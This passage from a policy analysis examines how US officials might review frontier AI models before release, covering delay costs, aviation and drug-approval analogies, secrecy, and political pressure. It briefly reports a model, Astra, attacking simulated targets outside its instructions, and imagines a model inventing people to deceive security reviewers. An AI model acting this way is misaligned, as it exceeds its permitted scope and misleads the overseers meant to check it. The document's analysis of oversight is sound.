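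METR called for investigations into the causes of the most serious incidents, ideally run or at least reviewed by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A legal right of access should therefore let evaluators choose which records and dates to examine. Amodei writes that Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators.

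### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation, which Amodei offered as a model for regulating AI, has long used evaluators inside companies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new aircraft design, but the law lets it delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees, who act for the regulator while the company pays them. The arrangement gives the FAA expertise that it could not easily afford, and American passenger airlines flew from February 2009 to April 2018 without a fatal accident.

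The 737 MAX exposed the weakness of this arrangement. Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down because of a single faulty sensor. During development Boeing let the software act at lower speeds and move the tail more than four times as far as first planned, but some FAA officials responsible for the review did not learn of the change. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In 2020 a House committee found that Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had failed to pass on important safety concerns.

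The Boeing case is a warning about embedded evaluators who depend on the company for their pay and careers. It applies less to embedded government staff, although they could also grow too close to the people they supervise. Congress responded in December 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the individual employees who do delegated work and by forbidding managers to interfere with them. An AI law could start with both rules. It should also require a new review when a developer substantially changes a model after testing, since Boeing's reviewers did not all examine the same version of MCAS.

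Aviation engineers also have an accepted target for catastrophic failures, roughly no more than one in a billion flight hours for each type of failure, and decades of accident records to check their methods against. AI evaluators have no agreed target and no long record that connects test scores to real harm. Requiring AI models to be certified like aircraft would not provide either.

Even with those advantages and a clear power to ground aircraft, the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after its first crash. The agency's analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA warned pilots while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came about three months after the estimate.

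## How long would review take, and what would the delay cost?

Bills in Congress would give officials between 21 and 60 days with a frontier model before its release. That is a long time in a field where a better model usually appears within about seven weeks. A developer would lose much less from the delay if its rivals also had to wait and officials ran their tests alongside the company's own. There is some evidence that a delay helps defenders prepare for cyberattacks, but very little on what everyone else loses by waiting.

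### What each period delays

The last column compares each period with seven weeks, the median time that recent models have stayed at the top of a widely used capability index.

| Source | Length | What has to wait | Share of seven weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure AI Development Act (Warner, July) | 21 days | Release | 43% |
| June executive order (voluntary) | Up to 30 days | Release to trusted partners | Up to 61% |
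| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | 30 days, or 60 if extended | Release | 61% or 122% |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act (Warner, September) | 45 days | Release | 92% |
| Anthropic's current practice | 14 days | Use of the model to build its successors | 29% |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days, or longer | Use of the model to build its successors | 122% to 184% |

Amodei's waiting period and Anthropic's 14-day version would not delay a release, because a company could sell a new model while its researchers waited to use it. A review before release would instead make customers wait while the researchers could already use the model. If a law required both a 45-day review and a 60-day research wait, a developer could start them on the same day and finish both in 60 days.

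The 21-day review in Warner's July bill could end without a result. Developers would have to give the NSA a model's weights and the software needed to run it. But *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, points out that release would not depend on the NSA finishing its tests, and that the bill doesn't specify what happens if they take longer. A developer that refused access would get a seven-day warning and then face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, that minimum is less than 0.1% of a day's revenue, so the company might accept the fine to launch earlier unless a court set a much higher one.

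### Seven weeks at the top

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks into a single capability score. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models held the top score, for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's GPT-4 had led for 352 days before that. A 45-day review would last almost as long as the median lead, so a developer might fear that its best model would be out of date almost as soon as it went on sale.

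Three of the six longest leads in Epoch's data ended when OpenAI surpassed its own model, not when a rival caught up. In October 2025 GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5 by less than half a point, well within the margin of error. Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader, and says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the jumps between leading models have become smaller and more frequent.

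A developer also loses less of its lead if every rival has to wait. Suppose company A finishes a model on 1 March and company B finishes a better one on 19 April. Without review, A leads for 49 days. If both models go through a 45-day review, A releases on 15 April and B on 3 June, so A still leads for 49 days, though its sales start later. If only A has to wait, its lead shrinks to four days. Which companies must wait can therefore matter more to a developer than how long the review takes.

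The extra delay is shorter still if officials test the model alongside the company. If A's own tests take 30 days, a 45-day review that starts at the same time adds only 15 days. Developers do not routinely publish how long their tests take, so outsiders can't tell how much of a typical review would overlap with the company's own tests.

### What users lose

Even if every developer waits equally, users get each new model later. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay against licensing, lists medical scans, drug discovery and finding software flaws among the things AI can help with. It argues that delaying a frontier model could do more harm than delaying a treatment for a disease, because the model could speed up work across the whole economy.

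The comparison leaves out the models people already have. A patient waiting for the first effective drug may have no good alternative, while someone waiting for a new model can use last month's. The loss is the difference between the two models for as long as the delay lasts. In 2026 an 8-point improvement on Epoch's index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, has taken about four months, so a 45-day delay would leave users with models roughly 3 points behind. No one has published a good estimate of what those points are worth in money or health.

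Whether a review is worth the delay depends heavily on how large a disaster it might prevent. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a new model is worth $20 million a day more to its users than the old one. A 45-day review would then cost them $900 million. It would break even if it had a 90% chance of preventing a $1 billion disaster, or a 0.9% chance of preventing a $100 billion one. People who agree on the cost of a delay may therefore still disagree about review because they have different views of how bad an AI disaster could be.

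A review can also change what users eventually get. The Cato Institute complains that Fable 5 returned from its suspension with guardrails that switch users to weaker models more often. Some users may find the switching more annoying than the suspension, because it continues after access returns.

### Defenders and attackers

The best evidence on delay concerns software flaws. Epoch AI (2026) counted the serious flaws disclosed each month by 21 large software and hardware organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple. The monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April was about 490. The count rose to about 1,550 in June and about 2,500 in July. Some of the increase may come from people searching harder after the publicity, but Epoch considers it almost certain that AI made flaws easier to find.

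*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, calls Anthropic's Glasswing a "differential access program", in which selected users get a model that the public cannot yet have. Glasswing partners had at least 63 days before the general release of Fable 5, counting from the announcement on 7 April, and they were already fixing flaws with Mythos Preview before then.

Even 63 days were probably too few. The number of disclosed flaws was still rising in July, and each flaw has to be repaired after it is found. Most cyberattacks exploit known flaws that companies have not yet patched, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Security teams often have to test a patch before installing it to make sure it doesn't crash their systems, and many patches require downtime. Attackers can move faster, and Anthropic estimated that Mythos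 wrote working attacks on Windows for about $2,000 each.

A delay helps defenders only if they have the model while attackers do not. If officials hold a model back from everyone, hospitals and banks go without a tool for finding their own security flaws. The June executive order could have this effect, because its 30-day period comes before the trusted partners get access. Officials could avoid this by giving some defenders access at the start of the review, although they would then be using the model before its testing was finished.

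Other developers also limit how long a head start can last. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Axios reported in June that some open models were already finding flaws about as well as Mythos. If a comparable open model arrives after four months, a 45-day review that denies defenders access to the model uses up more than a third of the time they could have spent preparing.

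### The race with China

Trump scrapped a planned signing of the executive order on 21 May because he feared it "could dull America's edge on AI technology", according to The Next Web. That draft contained a 90-day review. He has since cited the risk of China catching up as a reason for lighter rules. Albergotti (2026) similarly warned in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that suspending Fable 5 could hurt the United States in its technology race with China.

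According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to late 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights, so the four-month lag of open models in 2026 is probably a better guide to the gap now. If only American models went through a 45-day review, customers would get an American model about two and a half months before a comparable Chinese one, instead of four.

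That would be a commercial loss, and it could leave less money for chips and research. But the company's own researchers could still use the model during review, and the government would have it from the first day. Developers who train their models on American models' answers would also have to wait longer for them. No published figures show how many customers moved to Chinese models while Fable 5 was offline, so any estimate of the commercial loss is a guess.

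The China argument is stronger against a long research wait. METR found in November that help from AI was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If a company lost all of that help for 90 days, it would lose about 45 days of progress. The real loss would be smaller, because its researchers could still use the previous model. But the wait would apply again to every substantially better model, and in the worst case three waits would use up a four-month lead.

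Amodei proposes lengthening the American lead over China. According to the Greek technology site Infocom, he wants Congress to block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off remote access from China to data centres. If those controls worked, American companies could wait without falling behind. Imposing the research wait before the controls were in place would be riskier.

### Time to find and fix faults

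It is harder to show that waiting makes models safer. OpenAI took one business day to fix the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, so the repair would hardly have delayed the launch if testers had found them a week earlier. Nobody has published what the extra testing found during GPT-5.6's 13-day delay, so it is unclear whether that delay made the model safer.

Anthropic's training delay of at least six weeks offers some evidence about a longer wait. The company moved staff to security work and reported finding and fixing over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is the company's own count, and it does not show how serious the issues were. Anthropic also chose how to use the time, whereas an outside review might not free any engineers for repairs, since some would be busy answering the testers' questions.

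A compulsory wait could also reduce the pressure to cut tests short. When a rival might launch next week, a company has a reason to skip a week of testing. If it hands its model to officials when its own tests begin and cannot release for 45 days, cutting those tests from 30 days to 20 won't let it release any sooner. But if officials accept only a model that has completed the company's tests, the same cut lets it release ten days sooner. A law should therefore let the review start before the company finishes its own tests.

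There is no direct evidence of this effect in AI, but drug regulation provides some support. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that drug companies have a strong motive to comply because they cannot enter the market without approval, whereas rich technology companies often treat fines as a budget item. A compulsory wait without an approval requirement would be a weaker incentive, because the company could release the model afterwards whatever the tests found.

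### Drug approval and merger review

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to decide on most new drugs within 10 months, or within 6 months if a drug could be a major improvement on existing treatments. For drugs with a new active ingredient, these periods start only after an initial 60 days. Both are much longer than 45 days, but officials spend most of that time examining trial results that the company has already collected, often over many years. AI testers would have to run many of their tests within the review period.

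In the 1970s critics complained of a "drug lag", because Americans often got new medicines later than Europeans. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees in return for meeting review deadlines. The agency hired more reviewers, and approvals became much faster. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the faster approvals saved at least twice as many years of life as unsafe drugs could have taken. The fee for a full application is now more than $4 million, so three such fees would exceed the annual budget of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre.

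Deadlines may also have made some decisions worse. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn for safety reasons than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, the deadlines led officials to rush some approvals, even though the fees helped by paying for more reviewers. That would be a good reason to fund AI testers before giving them a short deadline.

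In *An FDA for AI?*, a 2024 paper from Harvard, Carpenter and Ezell see many reasons to think that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI badly. They cite the difficulty of defining the product, deep uncertainty about possible harms, and risks that may spread from one person to another. A developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools after approval, whereas a drug's chemical formula stays the same. Nobody can run a trial to measure how often a model causes a catastrophe, as doctors do to count a drug's side effects. These differences make it harder to say when a review of a model is complete.

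Merger law offers a shorter review. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. If officials do nothing, the merger can go ahead. If they are worried, they can demand more documents, and the companies must supply them and then normally wait another 30 days. Supplying the documents and waiting again can take many months in practice. Officials have to go to court to block a merger. They demand more documents in only a few percent of cases, so most companies face a short and predictable wait.

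This is close to the design of Gottheimer and Lawler's bill, and it works well when most cases are harmless. But merger officials can often spot a worrying deal from the companies' market shares, while AI testers may have to run long tests before they know which models deserve more attention. Mistakes can also be harder to correct with AI models, because officials can sue to break up a merger years later but cannot recall published weights.

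### Ways to shorten the wait

Letting developers release a model if officials miss the review deadline protects them from slow officials, but a dangerous model can get through because the testers were busy. Epoch's data list at least a dozen notable models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI between 5 February and 9 June 2026, or about one every ten days, even if variants of the same model count once. If each needed a 45-day review, officials would have more than four models to test at a time, on average. A developer could make it harder to finish a review on time by handing over poor documentation and waiting for the deadline to pass.

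Congress could start the review period only when the developer has supplied everything the testers need, though officials could then stall by asking for more. Letting officials issue a stop order after the deadline would also help. If they found a danger late, they could still act on a model that runs on its developer's own computers, but they would be too late to stop an open-weight model that had already been released.

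Staged release lets trusted users benefit while testing continues. It worked reasonably well for Mythos Preview, but someone has to choose the users. Large technology companies were the obvious partners because so many people depend on their software. This gave them months with a model that their smaller competitors could not use. Each additional partner is another place where someone could steal or misuse the model. A small trusted group may also miss tricks that millions of ordinary users would try.

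A lighter review for minor updates would save a lot of time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April and Opus 4.8 on 28 May. If a 45-day review of Opus 4.7 had begun on its release date, customers would have got it on 31 May, three days after Opus 4.8 was ready. Opus 4.7 scored less than one point higher than Opus 4.6 on Epoch's index, and Opus 4.8 scored about two points higher than Opus 4.7.

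But a small gain in a general score can hide a large gain in one dangerous skill. Mythos Preview's success rate on AISI's main attack simulation, for example, doubled between versions in about a month. A developer could also avoid full review by splitting one big advance into several small ones. To prevent this, officials could compare each update with the last fully reviewed model rather than the last one released. They would still need a short test of hacking and biological skills for every update, and a check of any change to the safeguards.

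Testing during training could shorten the wait before release more than any of these measures. Officials could build their tests and learn how the model works before it is finished. However, a model can change a great deal late in training, when developers teach it to follow instructions and use tools. Its safeguards may not exist until shortly before launch, so good early results could give false reassurance. Testers would still need time with the final version, and the developer would have to tell them about every important change since the earlier tests.

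## How much should be public, and who checks the officials?

Officials could publish most of what they use to assess a model without helping an attacker. The exceptions are test questions, working attack methods and some intelligence, which a judge or a congressional committee could examine in private. Openness would make abuse of the power to block a release easier to spot, but would not prevent it. Limits on officials' discretion might prevent it, though each limit adds delay or leaves some danger uncovered.

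### Criteria

If the criteria are public, developers can build their models to meet them, and outsiders can check whether officials hold all developers to the same standard. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026), though critical, includes one argument for secrecy. If the government classifies its benchmark, adversaries can't work out which exploits it can detect. Another reason for secrecy is that developers may train their models to do well on tests they have seen.

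Both arguments apply much more to the contents of a test than to the standard. An agency could announce that it will restrict any model that takes over a hardened company network in more than half of its attempts, but keep the network's design secret. For years the Federal Reserve published the imaginary recession used in its stress tests and each large bank's result, but not the full models behind the results, partly so that banks could not arrange their holdings to suit them. An agency can also release old tests once it has replaced them, so that researchers can check whether it was measuring the right things.

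### Test results

Published results help customers choose a model and help other testers improve their methods. Senator Budd cited the benefit to other testers when he asked the White House to let CAISI publish again. According to his office, he also called the NSA's expertise critical, so he saw no conflict between classified testing and public research.

Publishing a full report can reveal instructions for an attack, an unrepaired flaw or a developer's trade secrets. It can also help criminals choose which model to try. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that officials told CAISI in June to pause its public reports while the administration carried out the executive order. Concern was growing at the time that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

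The concern that reports could help hackers is a better reason to edit them than to withhold them. Britain's AI Security Institute published success rates, running times and costs for models' attacks on simulated networks. These figures are much more useful to a legislator than to a hacker. Officials can also wait until a developer has fixed a flaw before they describe it.

Anthropic's June framework has a sensible rule for redactions. A developer could remove trade secrets and anything that would materially compromise public safety, the model's security or national security, but it would have to note what kind of material it had removed. The independent evaluator would then judge whether the redactions were appropriate. Without that check, a company could call any embarrassing paragraph a trade secret. Government reports need a similar check, perhaps by an inspector general, because officials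 could also remove material that embarrasses them.

### Decisions and their reasons

When officials publish a decision with reasons, the developer can contest it and other developers learn what to avoid. But the reasons may expose an intelligence source, or draw attackers to a model with a known way around its safeguards. The June letter to Anthropic, which became public only because Bloomberg published it, cited the legal powers but did not explain the danger.

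A workable compromise is a public order that states the legal power it relies on, the type of danger, the remedy and the expiry date. A secret annex with the evidence would go to a judge and to the intelligence committees in Congress. Courts have some experience with secret evidence. In 2024 the Justice Department offered it to a federal appeals court in defence of the law that required TikTok's owner to sell the app or leave the American market, and the judges upheld the law without relying on that evidence. A developer can't easily answer evidence it can't see, so its lawyers should be able to read the annex if they have security clearances.

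Officials would also need to publish which models they approve. If they published only a list of blocked models, the public could not tell whether they had approved an equally dangerous model from a company they favored.

### Dealings between officials and companies

The Fable 5 order began with a remark in a phone call about something else. Private contacts like this matter because start-ups usually can't reach the Treasury secretary the way large companies can, and because officials may use a conversation about safety to ask for something unrelated. But publishing these conversations may make engineers less frank about flaws, and could disclose a launch date, which can move a company's share price.

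The Federal Communications Commission has a lobbying disclosure rule that could work for AI review. For many kinds of pending decision, a company that lobbies commission officials must put a summary of the discussion on the public record, usually within two business days, though it can ask to keep parts confidential. An AI agency could log who met, when, and about which model. The log would show who had access to officials, but it would miss any hint that both sides chose to leave out.

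Congress has the same problem with its own meetings. In 2023 the Senate's leader, Chuck Schumer, held nine closed-door forums on AI at which technology executives spoke to senators. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that the secrecy contributed to the failure of later bills because the press and public could not follow the proposals. Schumer blamed Republicans for abandoning the talks. Secrecy was probably not the main cause, but public hearings would at least have left a record of what the companies asked for.

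### What the White House could release

The White House's August framework for testing models' hacking ability mixes material that officials have good reason to hide with material that they don't.

| Part of the framework | Status | A workable compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tests | Classified | Keep them secret, and release retired tests |
| Threshold for coverage | Classified, but shared with developers "as appropriate" | Describe the level of ability in general terms |
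| Steps, timing and choice of trusted partners | Unclassified but withheld | Publish in full |
| Participants and results | No duty to disclose | List each model after its release, with a short summary |

On 9 September, a coalition of more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to President Trump asking him to publish the framework. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that they requested "the parameters of the process". Officials could have granted much of this request without releasing any test questions. The coalition argued that secrecy entrenches the largest laboratories. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out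 of the preview.

The Cato Institute (2026) objected that a "black box" testing regime fails at its most basic purpose, which is to make people trust the models. Hickok noted that the June order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. She also wrote that nobody could get the criteria or results through freedom of information requests. This may overstate the limits on access to the procedure, which is unclassified and could be requested from the Treasury, although agencies can take months to answer and may claim an exemption.

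Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the secrecy on the grounds that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so officials have little to hide. On this view, the real use of the reviews is to give the government a head start on new hacking abilities, for attack as well as defence, and any government would want to keep that private.

This is a good argument for secrecy in an intelligence programme. But if the framework is mainly an intelligence programme, customers can learn little about a model's safety from the fact that its developer took part, and the framework would be a poor basis for a power to block releases. In September Sam Altman said OpenAI had submitted Astra for review and called the process "productive". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* points out that neither OpenAI nor the government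 had to release the results. Later that month the public learned from the British institute that Astra had carried out simulated supply-chain attacks against targets outside its instructions.

### Why officials want discretion, and why others fear it

A list of dangers written in early 2026 would have included hacking, but probably not hundreds of test agents working together to break into another company, or a model inventing people to argue with security reviewers. Officials with discretion can respond to such surprises within hours, without waiting for a new rule.

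The same freedom lets officials favour friends and punish critics, and it makes personal relations matter more than they should. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that, during the June suspension, a source familiar with the administration's thinking complained that Anthropic had not appreciated its "ideological differences" with the administration. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent had earlier won over the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, who helped reopen contact with the company. It also reports that Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, clashed.

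This doesn't prove that officials acted from spite. The White House said it had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier because it had learned that a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. But a company's ideology has no bearing on whether its model can hack into a hospital's systems, and a developer with several open disputes may reasonably wonder whether conceding one would help it in another.

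### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The best-documented charge of political pressure concerns Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks. It refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded "all lawful use". On 27 February and 3 March 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, told every federal agency to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even on non-military work.

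The Pentagon argued that restrictions a supplier trains into a model might make it fail on a mission the department considers lawful. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends this view for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks the Pentagon can't base its plans on an essential supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses. Anthropic replied that officials had misused a national security law to punish it for speaking out.

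Two courts reached opposite results on government designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin called the government's own record of its reasons "slim". According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), she found that officials wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no articulable basis for believing that it would sabotage its model. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one.

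The two designations rested on different laws. The one before Judge Lin requires a risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The other covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, and the appeals court decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that its motives didn't matter, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat a contractor's honest enforcement of its restrictions as this kind of risk. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic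 PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The Pentagon was choosing a supplier, which any customer may do, and neither court considered whether Claude was too dangerous to release. The case is still relevant to a power to block releases, because it shows that when the conditions for using a power are loosely worded, officials can win in court even if another judge finds that they acted out of resentment. Officials with two similar powers also get two chances to win, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government had to win only once to create risks for Anthropic and its customers. The FRONTIER Act would avoid part of this problem by giving officials one power over imminent catastrophes and sending challenges to final orders to one court.

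Written reasons also mattered. Judge Lin could test the government's motives because the government had to produce a record, and the thin record counted against it.

### The director who lasted four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run CAISI. He was out after four days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, which cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic. Burns had moved across the country and given up Anthropic equity to take the job.

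The Commerce Department gave a milder account to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. A department official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. It had picked Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, while Burns was still going through the hiring formalities.

It was reasonable to hesitate over letting Burns oversee tests of models from Anthropic, his former employer. But he had given up his equity, and a rule keeping him out of decisions about the company could have dealt with most of the remaining conflict of interest. Commerce gave no specific objection to him, so outsiders can't tell whether officials feared bias or wanted to snub a company they were fighting. Officials didn't have to explain, because no law sets the director's term or the grounds for removal. Congress could set both and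 require Senate confirmation, although confirmation can take months and leave the post empty.

Policies can also depend on individuals. Cairncross, one of the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing, left the administration in November after a week of failures in air travel, banking and other systems. A person close to the White House said Trump had supported firing him, while Axios called the departure amicable, according to The Times of Israel's *White House cyber director fired after national tech outages* (2026). Because the instruction to CAISI was informal, his successor could drop it or keep it without telling anyone.

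### Safeguards and what they cost

Anthropic's June framework gives lawmakers the option of requiring an agency to hold equally capable models to the same standard. Such a rule might have helped Anthropic later that month. A Wall Street Journal reporter told PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that many security experts who had read Amazon's report on Fable 5 thought other models could do similar things and officials had overreacted. But officials have to test a model's rivals to know which are equally capable. If they tested three rivals one after another and each took a week, a suspect model could stay on sale for three more weeks. Congress could let officials restrict the suspect model first, with the order ending if they haven't tested its rivals within 30 days.

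Requiring a court order also adds days of delay, and it may protect developers less than they hope. Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, 23 days after Hegseth's formal decision. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation before it. The court described the harm to Anthropic as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. It weighed that harm against the Pentagon's interests in an active military conflict, which most cases about releasing a model would not involve. But a judge who hears that a model threatens national security may still see the developer's lost sales as a relatively contained harm.

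An independent board, with members from both parties serving fixed terms, would make it harder for one official to act on a grudge. But its members would need time to read the evidence and vote, so an official could issue a temporary order that lapses unless the board confirms it within ten days. The board would offer less protection if the president could dismiss members for their votes, and the Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to prevent such dismissals.

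Expiry dates make officials justify an order again if they want to extend it, but an order can do damage before then, as the 18-day suspension of Fable 5 did. And if the danger outlasts the order and the agency misses the renewal date, the model can go back on sale while it is still dangerous.

Reports to Congress cause almost no delay, because officials can send them after acting. They can also include secret evidence. But a report does not stop anything by itself, and members of the president's party may be reluctant to press him about it.

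### Could a narrow trigger be met in time?

A fixed trigger limits officials' discretion by setting out in advance what they must find before they can act. The narrowest proposed triggers could take effect too late. The AI Kill Switch Act requires an incident first. Anthropic's October draft requires an imminent risk of catastrophe, but the clearest proof that an attack is imminent may appear only once someone has started one, so an official who waited for that proof would rarely act before the harm occurred.

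These triggers guard against abuse by requiring evidence of an enormous harm. Congress could instead require specific test results. For example, the law could let officials hold a model if it completed a standard simulated attack in more than half of its runs and skilled testers got past its safeguards within 40 hours. A second team could repeat both tests, which would leave little room for favouritism, and a model could fail them months before anyone used it in an attack.

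Such a rule would be hard to keep up to date. GPT-6 Astra's results on the British institute's hardest network might have met the first condition, but the institute published them only after the model's release had begun. Within a year most new frontier models might meet that condition, and officials would have to hold them all or raise the threshold. Some dangers have no comparable test. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the main requirements in OpenAI's blueprint, including its tests for severe risks, depend on methods that do not yet exist.

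Officials would therefore have to keep rewriting the trigger, which also takes judgment. But a general rule applies to every developer, and officials normally have to propose it in public, so it is harder to aim at one company than an individual order is.

Fixed rules don't cover dangers nobody has thought of, so officials could have a separate power to hold any model for 14 days, or longer with a judge's approval. A vindictive official could still misuse those two weeks, which are more than a quarter of the time a leading model typically keeps its lead.

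### Officials who never use the power

Officials might be too dependent on AI companies to act at all, though critics of discretion mostly worry that they will act too readily. According to Hatheway, private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. CAISI is also the industry's main contact in government, a role that fits poorly with examining the industry independently. If a small office needs a company's engineers to explain one model and the company's consent to see the next, its staff have good reason to accept the engineers' explanation.

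Officials also have an incentive to do nothing, because customers and the developer's shareholders complain at once when a harmless model is blocked, but nobody sees a disaster that officials prevent. Even the US aviation regulator let the 737 MAX keep flying after its first crash.

The Fable 5 order shows that American officials will sometimes stop a model from a leading developer, but that developer was already fighting the administration in court. Officials only made a request of OpenAI, which had no such dispute with them. The cases also differed because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was not yet on sale, so they don't settle whether officials would stop a model from a company they were on good terms with.

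Many of the safeguards against overreach also make inaction more likely, because each one adds a step at which a cautious official can give up. One remedy is to give the secretary ten days, after an evaluator reports a serious danger, to act or to send Congress written reasons for not acting. If the secretary did neither, the evaluator could ask a court to order a decision, though the court would not dictate what the decision should be. Officials who have to sign their names to inaction might block too many releases, so this requirement would work best alongside quick appeals.

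Officials also need enough testers and computing power of their own to disagree with a company about its model. The Commerce Department's testing centre can't afford much of either on its present budget.
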